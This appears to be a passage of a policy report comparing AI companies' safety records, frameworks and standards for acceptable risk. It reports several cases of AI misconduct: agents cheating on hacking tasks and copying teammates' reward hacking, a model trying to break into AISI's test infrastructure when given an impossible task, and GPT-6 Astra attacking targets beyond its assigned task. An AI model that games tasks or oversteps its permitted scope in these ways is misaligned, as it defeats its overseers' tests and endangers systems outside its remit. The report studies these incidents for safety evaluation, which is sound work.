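| Gray Swan (lower is better) | Share of runs in which an agent cheated | 4.1% (Fable 5.2) | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

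OpenAI and Anthropic take the top two places in all three rankings, and Musk's company does badly in the two that include it. Anthropic ranks above OpenAI in the index, but OpenAI's best model cheats less than Anthropic's.

Google's results suggest one reason why a company's conduct can differ from its policy. A company has one safety framework but many models, and Google's worst model on this test cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Much of a model's behaviour probably comes from details of its training that a framework doesn't cover. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly concluded from its own tests of hacking ability that how a developer trains a model substantially affects how often it cheats. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time, but cheating did not consistently rise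 or fall with capability.

Policies also cover things that a cheating test doesn't measure. A company whose model almost never cheats might still have no plan for what to do if its next model could help someone build a biological weapon. Timing matters too, because the index's reviewers looked at the tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had successors by the time Gray Swan launched its tracker.

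Conduct may seem a better guide than policy, since companies can write whatever they like in a policy. Cheating on small tasks does seem to matter. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the concern that such cheating predicts worse behaviour where more is at stake. AISI saw something close to that when it accidentally gave a model an impossible task. The model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

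The measured rate of cheating depends a good deal on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Adding a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant failure cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models sometimes cheated more when told not to. A few sentences in the prompt could therefore change a developer's rank.

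How often an agent cheats also depends on the other agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six advanced models. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated once they had seen a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of agents cheated too. If a company's customers run agents in teams, testing the agents alone may make them look safer than they are.

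One good result also does not show how a company's models behave in general. Two months before Gray Swan ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Does a high score mean less risk?

A scorecard that relies on public documents partly measures how much a company publishes. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims, has to assume that official reports are truthful, and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. It does not grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. Wang and colleagues did grade it, so a zero in their study may mean that a company has weak security, or that it has good security but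 does not disclose it. Only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company can have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret.

A company can also get a high grade despite a failure that reviewers can't see. The index's reviewers gave Anthropic the best grade for its safety framework a month before the company disclosed the eleven-month gap in its filters against help with biological weapons. The gap had lasted for most of the year before the grading, but the reviewers could not have known of it from public evidence. Someone with inside access might have found it, though METR's reviews show that such access also has limits.

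A company can also raise its grade without making anything safer. One of the ten indicators for information sharing is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. A careless company might sign that statement without changing its practices, even though a more careful company might have honest reasons to refuse.

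These indicators have a small effect, but it can be enough to change a grade. If every reviewer weighted the ten indicators equally and raised a company from an F to an A on one of them, its domain score would rise by 0.4 and its overall score by about 0.07. xAI, which did not answer the survey this time, scored 0.65 overall, so that increase would lift it past the 0.7 needed for a D-.

On the index's web page, the Future of Life Institute lists ways for companies to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Publishing a whistleblowing policy, for example, would take only modest effort. But the list also includes larger changes, such as Anthropic restoring its promise to pause or OpenAI's leaders giving up their power to overrule the company's safety advisers, and a company that made one of these would have earned its better grade.

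#### Disagreement among graders

Two members of Wang's team scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. The team calls this substantial agreement, which seems a little generous for yes-or-no questions. About half of the final answers were yes, so two people answering at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. The team settled the other 117 scores by discussion and published its reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

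Nobody outside the institute can do the same for the index, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. This matters when a score is close to a boundary. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's results table gives it a C, but the text calls it a C+ in one place. If all seven reviewers had graded a domain and one of them had graded OpenAI a full letter higher, its overall score would have risen by about 0.024, enough for a C+. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is surely meaningless. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI looks more reliable, but it is hard to say how reliable without the individual grades.

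Reviewers who choose their own weights can also treat companies unevenly. The institute reports that the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on it. Anthropic still had the best grade in that domain, but the uneven treatment may have narrowed its lead.

#### Who chose the reviewers

The institute chose the panelists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the panelists who share the institute's worries about catastrophic risk, has set an especially demanding standard. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the previous edition, quotes him asking for proof that companies can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million,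 a figure like those regulators require for nuclear reactors. No AI company could provide such proof, so a reviewer who applied this standard strictly would fail them all.

A less worried panel would probably have given higher grades in existential safety, but it is less clear that the ranking would have changed. A strict reviewer gives every company lower grades, and the lowest-ranked companies mostly lack things that less worried experts would also want, such as a published framework or a way for staff to report problems.

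#### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It said that its customers decide how to adapt its models and which safety controls to add, and that leaving those choices to a few companies "behind closed doors" is itself a risk.

This is partly right. One indicator measures whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it, which is much harder to prevent once they have their own copy. Mistral would do better on a scorecard that gave credit for outside scrutiny of the weights or for spreading power more widely. But people who can add controls to a model can also remove them, and openness doesn't fully explain Mistral's poor grades. Mistral could have published a safety framework, as it promised at Seoul, and answered the survey without closing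 its models, but it has no framework and did not respond.

Chinese and Western companies are also hard to compare because Chinese companies do much of what Western companies promise voluntarily under binding rules or official guidance, and so may have less reason to publish policies of their own. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them account for this, then concluded that the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflected the rules around them. This makes it hard to tell whether those grades reflect the companies' own conduct or their country's regulation.

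#### The case for grading anyway

The institute argues that, without a common scale, the public has only companies' scattered claims about themselves. Companies also disclose information in its survey that they would not otherwise publish. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also pointed out that more than half of them now take part, after showing little or no interest at first.

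Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying so, and participation has not clearly grown recently. Five companies answered for the winter edition and five for the summer one, when xAI dropped out. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing more about its safety work. The grades may have prompted it to publish more, but it also faced new legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. Wang and colleagues cite firmer evidence from an older index of technology companies' respect for users' rights, which a researcher found had given campaigners clear and newsworthy information. This suggests scorecards can strengthen outside pressure even when they are too rough to measure risk.

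### First place and C+

The institute told its reviewers to grade the companies against an absolute standard and not to rank them. But readers still rank the companies by sorting the nine scores. Anthropic's result can therefore be reported in two ways, as first place or as a C+.

A company's rank depends on how the other companies score. Anthropic would still have come first, with a D+, if it, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each scored a full point lower, and it would have come second without doing anything differently if OpenAI had scored 2.70. Anthropic's C+ reflects the reviewers' judgment of how far it falls short of what they think a company should do, so another company's failures should not improve that grade.

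The scale may not be perfectly fixed in practice. The institute's grading sheets show the evidence on all nine companies side by side, so a reviewer who has just read that several published nothing on a subject may be more impressed by one that published something. The summer edition also had one new reviewer and two new indicators, so Anthropic's C+ in July may not be exactly equivalent to its C+ in December 2025.

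Which headline is more useful depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers mainly needs to know which is better, so a ranking is enough if it covers the risks that matter to the hospital. A legislator deciding whether companies can be left to regulate themselves needs to know whether the best of them is good enough, which a ranking doesn't show. The panel judged that it is not.

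## Five standards for judging a company, and how their verdicts differ

Anthropic's first place and its C+ rest on the same evidence, judged by different standards. People who argue about AI companies use five, often without saying which:

- *The company's own word*: whether it did what it promised.
- *Its rivals' conduct*: whether it is safer than its competitors.
- *The best practice available*: whether it uses the best safeguards that anyone knows how to build.
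- *A fixed level of acceptable risk*: whether the danger it poses is below a set limit.
- *The world without the company*: whether people would be safer if it did not exist.

A company can pass some of these and fail others on exactly the same facts.

### An invented case

Suppose that A, B and C are the only companies building advanced AI, and that everyone knows each one's chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The chance is 0.1% for A, 0.5% for B and 2% for C. A had promised to keep its risk at 0.05%. A known safeguard would reduce it to 0.04%, but A hasn't installed it. The public tolerates a risk of 0.001% from any one company. The companies and figures are invented, and nobody knows any real company's risk this precisely.

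| Standard | What A's 0.1% is compared with | Verdict on A | What A must do to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own word | The 0.05% it promised | Fails, at twice the promised level | Halve its risk |
| Its rivals' conduct | 0.5% and 2% | Passes, as the safest of the three | Nothing |
| Best practice | The 0.04% it could reach | Fails, at 2.5 times that level | Install the safeguard |
| A fixed level | The 0.001% the public tolerates | Fails, at 100 times that level | Cut its risk by 99% |
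| The world without A | Whatever B and C would do if A closed | Depends on a prediction | Depends on the same prediction |

These verdicts are all correct. A's press office can truthfully call it the safest company in the industry, and a critic can truthfully reply that it broke its promise and that its risk is 100 times the tolerated level. They can agree on all the facts and still disagree about the company because they are judging it by different standards.

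Installing the safeguard would bring A up to best practice and let it keep its promise, since 0.04% is below 0.05%. But A would still be at 40 times the level the public tolerates.

### What each standard needs and how it fails

To judge a company by its own word, an outsider needs the text of the promise and a record of what the company did. This standard rewards companies for being predictable, which helps governments and customers who rely on their promises. Its weakness is that the company chooses what to promise. If A had promised 0.2%, it would have kept its word without being any safer, and C could keep its word by promising 3%. A company that promises nothing can't break a promise, so this standard can be hardest on the companies that promise the most.

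Comparing a company with its rivals requires the same kind of information about every company, such as results from one test run on all their models, but it doesn't require knowing how large the risk is. A company does well by this standard if it is ahead of its rivals, however good or bad they are, so the standard can't show that a whole industry is too dangerous.

Applying the best-practice standard requires knowing which safeguards exist, whether they work and what they cost. Regulators in other fields already use versions of it, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe two in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Under one, a risk is acceptable if the operator uses the "best available technology". Under the other, it is acceptable once it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the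 benefit.

This standard rewards companies for adopting safeguards that others have already worked out. The Future of Life Institute, for example, recommends that Google DeepMind establish an executive risk officer. Anthropic already has a Responsible Scaling Officer, so the request is feasible. The standard also doesn't drop when a rival gets careless, because the safeguards are still known. But the best that anyone can do may still be far from safe, as A's 0.04% is. The standard may even discourage companies from looking for new safeguards, since they would then have to install whatever they found.

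A fixed level requires an estimate of the actual risk and a decision about how much is tolerable, and both are hard to get. A company passes only if it makes the danger small enough, whatever its promises or rank. But in the invented case, A and C get the same verdict even though C is 20 times as dangerous. A company just under the limit also has no reason to reduce the risk further, unless the rule requires it to keep doing so where it reasonably can.

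### The world without the company

A company's verdict under the counterfactual standard depends on what everybody else would do if the company closed. Under this standard, a company can get credit for making its rivals safer, which doesn't count under the other four.

With all three invented companies running, their yearly chances of causing a catastrophe add up to 2.6%. Adding them slightly overstates the total, by about 0.01 percentage points, because two companies could cause a catastrophe in the same year. If A closed and nothing else changed, the total would be 2.5%. But B and C would probably react, and the verdict on A depends on how they react.

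| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stays | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| A leaves and B takes its place | none | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| A leaves and its rivals slow down | none | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

Suppose A's customers and researchers move to B, which grows faster and takes more risks now that it has no careful competitor. A's exit then makes the world slightly more dangerous. Suppose instead that B and C had been rushing to keep up with A. Without A, they take more time, and the total falls by 0.4 points. A's conduct is the same in both cases, so the verdict depends entirely on what we assume about its rivals.

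A's presence lowers total risk only if its exit would raise its rivals' combined risk by more than A's own risk. Here the break-even point is a rise of 0.1 percentage points, from 2.5% to 2.6%. B's expansion would raise the rivals' combined risk by 0.2 points, so A's presence helps. A slowdown would lower it by 0.3 points, so A's presence does harm.

Nobody can test which assumption is right, because we can't observe how the industry would have developed under different conditions, and a company's leaders have an obvious reason to prefer the assumption that flatters them. Amodei, for example, defends Anthropic's place among the leading developers by arguing that its example raises standards across the industry.

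Even if A is right that the world needs it, that doesn't excuse its failure to install the safeguard. A could stay open and cut its risk to 0.04%, which would bring the total down to 2.54% if B and C carried on as before. Someone who asks only whether the world is better with A than without it will miss this option.

The counterfactual standard can also clear everyone who jointly caused a harm, but courts don't always accept that defence. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two of them is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five mining companies liable, even though the worker would still have fallen ill after working in only four of the mines.

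### Grading on a curve

Comparing a company with its rivals is like grading on a curve, where the best papers in the class get top marks however good or bad they are. Suppose C gets careless and its risk doubles from 2% to 4%. A's risk is still 0.1%, but that is now about a fifteenth of the industry average instead of about a ninth. A looks better even though it has changed nothing and the total risk to the public has risen from 2.6% to 4.6%.

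A can even improve its standing while becoming more dangerous. If C's risk rose to 5% while A's doubled to 0.2%, A's risk would be a smaller fraction of the average than it was at the start.

Judging companies relative to their competitors does more harm once companies use that standard to make decisions. Some safety frameworks let a company loosen its safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies also take into account the systems they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

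### "Better than the others" and "good enough"

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in October that a company can be both "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". People often miss this distinction and conclude that a company is good enough because it is better than the others. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifice, and with a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture still inadequate.

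Deciding whether Anthropic is better than OpenAI or Google requires comparing what the companies do. Deciding whether it is good enough also requires a view on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz thinks that if this mainly takes care and excellent operations, Anthropic has some operations to fix but could plausibly succeed. If the problems go well beyond that, he thinks the outlook is grim for every company. Two people can therefore agree on the ranking and still disagree about whether the top-ranked company should be allowed to continue.

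The same post covers an argument between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Calvin had listed nine things that counted against Anthropic, including its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and its withdrawal of unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei agreed that some of the examples were mistakes, but argued that the safety measures that had cost Anthropic money over the past year, such as its strong biological safeguards and its support for California's Senate Bill 53, far outweighed them. Mowshowitz accepted that these measures were expensive but thought other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

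A willingness to lose money is decent evidence that a company means what it says about safety. It doesn't show that the company is safe enough, or even safer than its rivals. In the invented case, company A could spend more on safety than B and C combined and still have a risk of 0.1%.

### How other industries decide what is safe enough

In several older industries, a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to show that they meet the standard.

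| Industry | Acceptable level | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| US airliners | For each catastrophic failure condition, about one in a billion per flight hour, or less | Federal Aviation Administration |
| US nuclear power | For people near a plant, no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| UK nuclear power | For a member of the public, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable; below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable | Office for Nuclear Regulation |
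| French trams and metros | Overall, at least as safe as any equivalent existing system | Government decree |
| Frontier AI | Mostly capability thresholds, rarely with a number for the risk | Each company |

#### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a binding rule for large aircraft. A catastrophic failure, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from a single fault. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains that nobody should expect such a failure during the working life of all aircraft of that type. It also gives a figure of one in a billion as guidance for meeting the rule. A calculated probability below that figure counts as evidence, but it isn't necessarily enough. The manufacturer also has to justify its assumptions and data.

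The figure came from aviation's accident record, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. Faults in aircraft systems accounted for roughly four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the people setting the standard aimed for less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target among them gives one in a billion flight hours for each failure.

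So a limit that now looks absolute began as a comparison with the industry's past. It works as a fixed standard because it doesn't loosen when another company does worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation regulator letting a company lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

#### Nuclear power

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its safety goals in a 1986 policy statement. For people living near a plant, the risk of dying promptly from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents that Americans generally face. A parallel goal limits the risk of fatal cancer from the plant to 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. These goals also make comparisons, but with the ordinary dangers of life, so a badly run reactor doesn't make the goals easier for other reactors to meet. The policy statement was not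 a regulation, although the NRC notes that it influenced various regulatory actions.

British regulators use two limits on risk. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk is between the two, the operator must keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable. A company that gets just below the higher limit therefore still has to reduce its risk, which a single limit would not require.

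#### European rail

French law sets an explicitly relative standard for guided transport, such as trams and metros. A new system must be "globally at least as good" as any equivalent existing system (*Mixing mainline and urban systems*, 2018). France has since extended the principle to automated road transport, and the *GAME Implementation guide for automated road transport systems (ARTS)*, from the French transport safety authority STRMTG, sets out a method of showing compliance. The European Commission (2013) allows several ways of showing that a significant change to a railway is acceptably safe, including compliance with codes of practice and comparison with similar systems.

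Under the French rule, a dangerous newcomer can't lower the standard, as it could if companies were graded on a curve. But the outcome depends on who enters first. If A had been first on the invented market, the rule would have kept out both B and C. If C had been first, B could have entered at 0.5%, 500 times the level the public tolerates. "At least as good" therefore protects people only if the existing system is already acceptably safe. Long safety records help show this for trams and metros, but advanced AI has no such record.

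"Globally" also allows trade-offs, so a system can be worse in one respect if it makes up for this elsewhere. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that AI companies' frameworks tend to judge each risk separately and often don't explain how to combine them. They consider it unclear whether one unacceptable risk should rule out a model that does well on all the others.

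### Could AI have a fixed limit?

Ziosi and colleagues found that some AI companies, such as Meta, use capability thresholds to decide when to halt release or development, while Anthropic and OpenAI use them to decide when to apply specific safeguards. Companies also often leave out a safety margin for mistakes in their tests or for safeguards that people get round.

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) offers some evidence of what the public would accept. It reports a survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even in return for solving climate change and 20 extra years of life. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years if that cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%. Expert forecasters, by contrast, estimate a 2% to 12% risk of an AI catastrophe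 by 2100.

The 4,000-fold gap in Noetel's title is shaky, because it compares a well-measured record of deaths with forecasts about a catastrophe that has never happened. The answers about trade-offs are more useful. They suggest that many people would reject even the lowest forecast risk, but also that the public is divided, since about half did not rule out a 1% risk. Somebody still has to decide the limit, and one survey in one country can only inform that decision.

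Regulators elsewhere have not found a scientific way to set a limit on risk either. According to Koessler and colleagues, some look at the risks people already take, such as driving, and a few weigh costs against benefits, but most seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. A fixed limit is therefore a political choice. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate people to make it, and encourage companies to experiment with their own limits in the meantime.

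Whoever sets the limit also has to say what it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers during a rocket launch, then switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which barely changed the overall level. For AI, a limit on each company would let the total risk grow with the number of companies. If 30 companies each met the invented limit of 0.001%, the public would face a risk of about 0.03% a year. The period matters too, since A's 0.1% a year would add up to about 7% by 2100.

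The most serious obstacle is that risk is hard to measure. AI has caused few large accidents from which to calculate a rate, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. Companies know most about what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A numerical limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended against using such a limit as a strict rule. They proposed that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would push a model past that level, and set capability thresholds there.

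Aviation offers a precedent for cases where nobody can calculate the risk. The FAA exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from its probability rule because too many different things can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Where a regulator can't yet estimate AI risk reliably enough to enforce a numerical limit, it could similarly require specific safeguards. The lack of an estimate is a poor reason to leave the whole decision to the companies.

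### The case for comparing companies

Comparing companies is much more practical than measuring absolute risk. Williams and colleagues note that the absolute risk from a model is hard to quantify, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, but that meaningful comparisons are still possible. Outsiders could never observe A's 0.1% directly, but they could give all three companies' models the same requests for help with a biological weapon and count how many each one refused. Those counts would provide some evidence, though incomplete, whereas a claim that A's risk is 100 times the tolerated level would in practice rest on somebody's estimate.

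Many decisions, like the hospital's choice of supplier, are also limited to existing companies. A researcher choosing an employer may think every company inadequate and still have to pick one. If enough customers and staff choose A because it is safer, C has a reason to change.

Relative measures can show improvement that a fixed limit would miss. If C cut its risk from 2% to 1%, it would reduce the risk to the public by one percentage point, ten times as much as A could by eliminating its own risk. But C would still fail a pass-or-fail test, because its risk would be far over the tolerated level, and it would still come last in a simple ranking. The improvement shows up only if someone measures the gaps between companies or compares C with its own past.

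A safer competitor also weakens the common excuse that building advanced AI unavoidably carries a high risk. C's 2% is hard to excuse this way when A builds advanced AI in the same market at 0.1%. A can't use the comparison to excuse its own 0.1%, because C's carelessness is no evidence that A can't do better.

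## Safety rules that loosen when a competitor does less

Several companies have safety frameworks that let them take competitors' weak safeguards into account when setting their own. They reason that once a rival has released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, stronger safeguards on their own model may protect nobody, because anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from the rival. OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards in that situation if certain conditions are met. Other companies make similar comparisons in less specific terms.

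### What a model's risk is compared with

This reasoning relies on marginal risk, which can depend as much on the baseline as on the model. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a dangerous pathogen with textbooks and a search engine, and a 10% chance with a company's new model. The model adds nine percentage points compared with no AI. If a rival's unprotected model already gives the novice a 9% chance, the new model adds only one point.

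| Baseline | What the company asks | What could make a dangerous model look safer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | What can people do with the model that they couldn't do without AI? | Very little |
| An earlier year | What does the model add to the tools of, say, 2021? | Nothing, since the year is fixed |
| The company's last model | How much riskier is this model than the one before it? | The company's own earlier releases |
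| A competitor's model | What does the model add to what a rival already offers? | A rival's careless release |

Only the last baseline lets a company justify weak safety measures by pointing to a competitor's. A company that compares each model with its predecessor can also let risk increase gradually, but it can't blame other companies for that.

Williams and colleagues of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general and object mainly to using competitors as the baseline. They found few parallels to this in other industries. The closest is virus research, where one more laboratory working with a virus that several others already study may add relatively little risk. But strict regulation limits how careless any of those laboratories can be.

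### What the frameworks allow

In October 2025 GovAI counted thirteen organisations with a published safety framework, a slightly different list from METR's twelve. At least six of the thirteen (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to competitors' models in their frameworks. Google and Meta have since changed theirs, and OpenAI has said it will.

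| Company | Version | How competitors' models count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Google | April 2026 | Rivals' models help determine whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable and whether security is adequate |
| Meta | April 2026 | Meta compares each model with similar models, its own and other companies' |
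| Microsoft | February 2025 | Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Amazon considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

#### OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to lower its own safety requirements if another developer releases a model that reaches one of OpenAI's two danger levels, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower its requirements in the affected area only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

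Critics objected at once, and Fortune (2025) reported that they singled out OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That line omits the clause's conditions, which make the clause considerably stricter than the line suggests.

The framework also considers rivals' safeguards elsewhere, with fewer conditions. Before any release of a model at the High level or above, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient. Among other things, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", which it judges from other companies' dangerous models and any public evidence of how well protected they are. In this routine assessment, OpenAI doesn't have to confirm anything rigorously or announce that a rival's weak safeguards affected its decision. The group decides case by case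 which safeguards are sufficient, so outsiders might not be able to tell if it had lowered its requirements, though OpenAI could argue that any real lowering would still have to meet the stricter conditions.

The danger level for biological weapons is better protected from loosening, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties, uses a 2021 baseline that does not change when a rival is careless. But under the Preparedness Framework, a careless rival may change what OpenAI has to do once its model reaches that level. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

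The clause may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023 according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention competitors' safeguards. In September OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework to justify releasing Astra.

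#### Google

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but kept a provision for adjusting its security when comparable public models had weaker protection.

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares Google's models with others in two decisions. When Google decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it considers the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If similar models have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google can also judge its security for a model's weights adequate if it matches or exceeds that of similar models.

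Google's condition is weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI has to stay more protective than its rival, whereas Google's security only has to be as good as that of comparable models, which could all be badly protected. Google doesn't specify how many models it must compare, or whether the standard is the best protected or the worst. But Google argues that some safeguards have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them, which is true of protection against theft if a thief can steal a similar model from somebody else.

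Google is more careful about models that could automate AI research. Its list of considerations for deciding whether such a model is safe to deploy does not include other companies' safeguards, although the same security comparison still applies.

#### Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Meta has made its safety rules less dependent on what its rivals do. Its February 2025 framework used a "uniquely enable" test, under which two companies could have released equally dangerous models in the same week and each could have argued that its own was not critical.

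Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced that test. The new threshold depends on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, which it can do even if another model would contribute just as much. Meta announced the change in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, which described the framework as "more rigorous", a fair description in this respect.

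Meta still compares its models with a "reference class" of similar ones, including other companies' models, to anticipate risks and decide which tests and safeguards might be suitable. It also considers incidents involving other models. Learning from those incidents could make Meta more cautious, which is different from using a competitor's weak safeguards to justify weakening its own.

Microsoft and Amazon made vaguer comparisons in their February 2025 frameworks. Microsoft considered what a model adds to "currently available tools and information", and explicitly included open-weight models. Amazon's thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyberattacks depended on whether a model gives substantially more help than public research or existing tools such as internet search. This kind of baseline may start out close to having no AI at all, but it changes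 as AI models become part of the available tools. Neither company promised to lower its safeguards in response to a rival. GovAI counts Amazon's reference as only a possible one.

Vague wording makes these provisions hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and often don't make clear who makes the final decision. A company with this much discretion could loosen its safety rules in response to a careless rival without invoking a clause about rivals.

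### What a company must find out before loosening

To justify lowering its safeguards because a competitor does less, a company has to show that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that the total risk would not rise. The company could be wrong about any of these, and GovAI found no explanation in the frameworks of how companies would check them.

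#### Is the rival's model as capable?

A company might overestimate how capable a rival's model is, since even its own model is hard to assess. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. It explained that tests to determine this become slower and less conclusive as a model approaches the threshold. Anthropic had complete access to that model, whereas a competitor usually has to rely on published test results, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes cooperated on evaluations, however.

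OpenAI has treated some of its own models as dangerous because it couldn't rule out that they had crossed a threshold, and that leads to stronger safeguards. If it made the same assumption about a rival's model, it would have a reason to weaken its own safeguards. The requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's capability is therefore important, because a company without it could loosen its safeguards based on a rumour.

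#### Are its safeguards really weaker?

A company that loosens its rules because a competitor seems to do less may be underestimating the competitor. Companies keep some safeguards secret for security or commercial reasons, and others can't be observed by talking to the model. For example, a model might answer a suspicious question while its developer flags the conversation, reviews it and closes the account. A company that tested only the model's answers would miss these steps. In its framework, OpenAI recognises this kind of monitoring as a way to stop malicious users whom the model has failed to refuse.

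Companies can also overestimate their own safeguards. Anthropic's filters were off on its human feedback platforms for eleven months, and during that time the company would have described itself as better protected than it was. Even if it had known everything about a rival's safeguards, it could not have reliably compared them with its own.

#### Will the total risk stay the same?

Even if the rival's model is just as capable and less protected, a company that lowers its own safeguards raises the risk of misuse unless would-be attackers know that the rival's model can help them and can easily switch to it. GovAI considers both assumptions questionable. An attacker may use the best-known model, or may lack the hardware and skill to run an open-weight one.

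The two models must also be no more useful together than separately, which GovAI thinks unlikely. One might be better at planning an attack and the other at writing the code for it, so a company that unlocks its model might help an attacker with the part that the other model does less well.

Companies also have to decide how large an increase counts. OpenAI's clause rules out a "meaningful" one, and Anthropic's policy at the time of GovAI's analysis referred to a "small" one, but neither company put a number on its term.

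If a company were 80% sure of each of the three findings, it would have only a 51% chance of being right about all three, assuming mistakes in one were unrelated to mistakes in the others. The company also has a commercial reason to want all three answers to be yes, since safeguards cost money and can delay a release. GovAI warns that this pressure could distort the company's judgement.

### Matching a rival with fewer users

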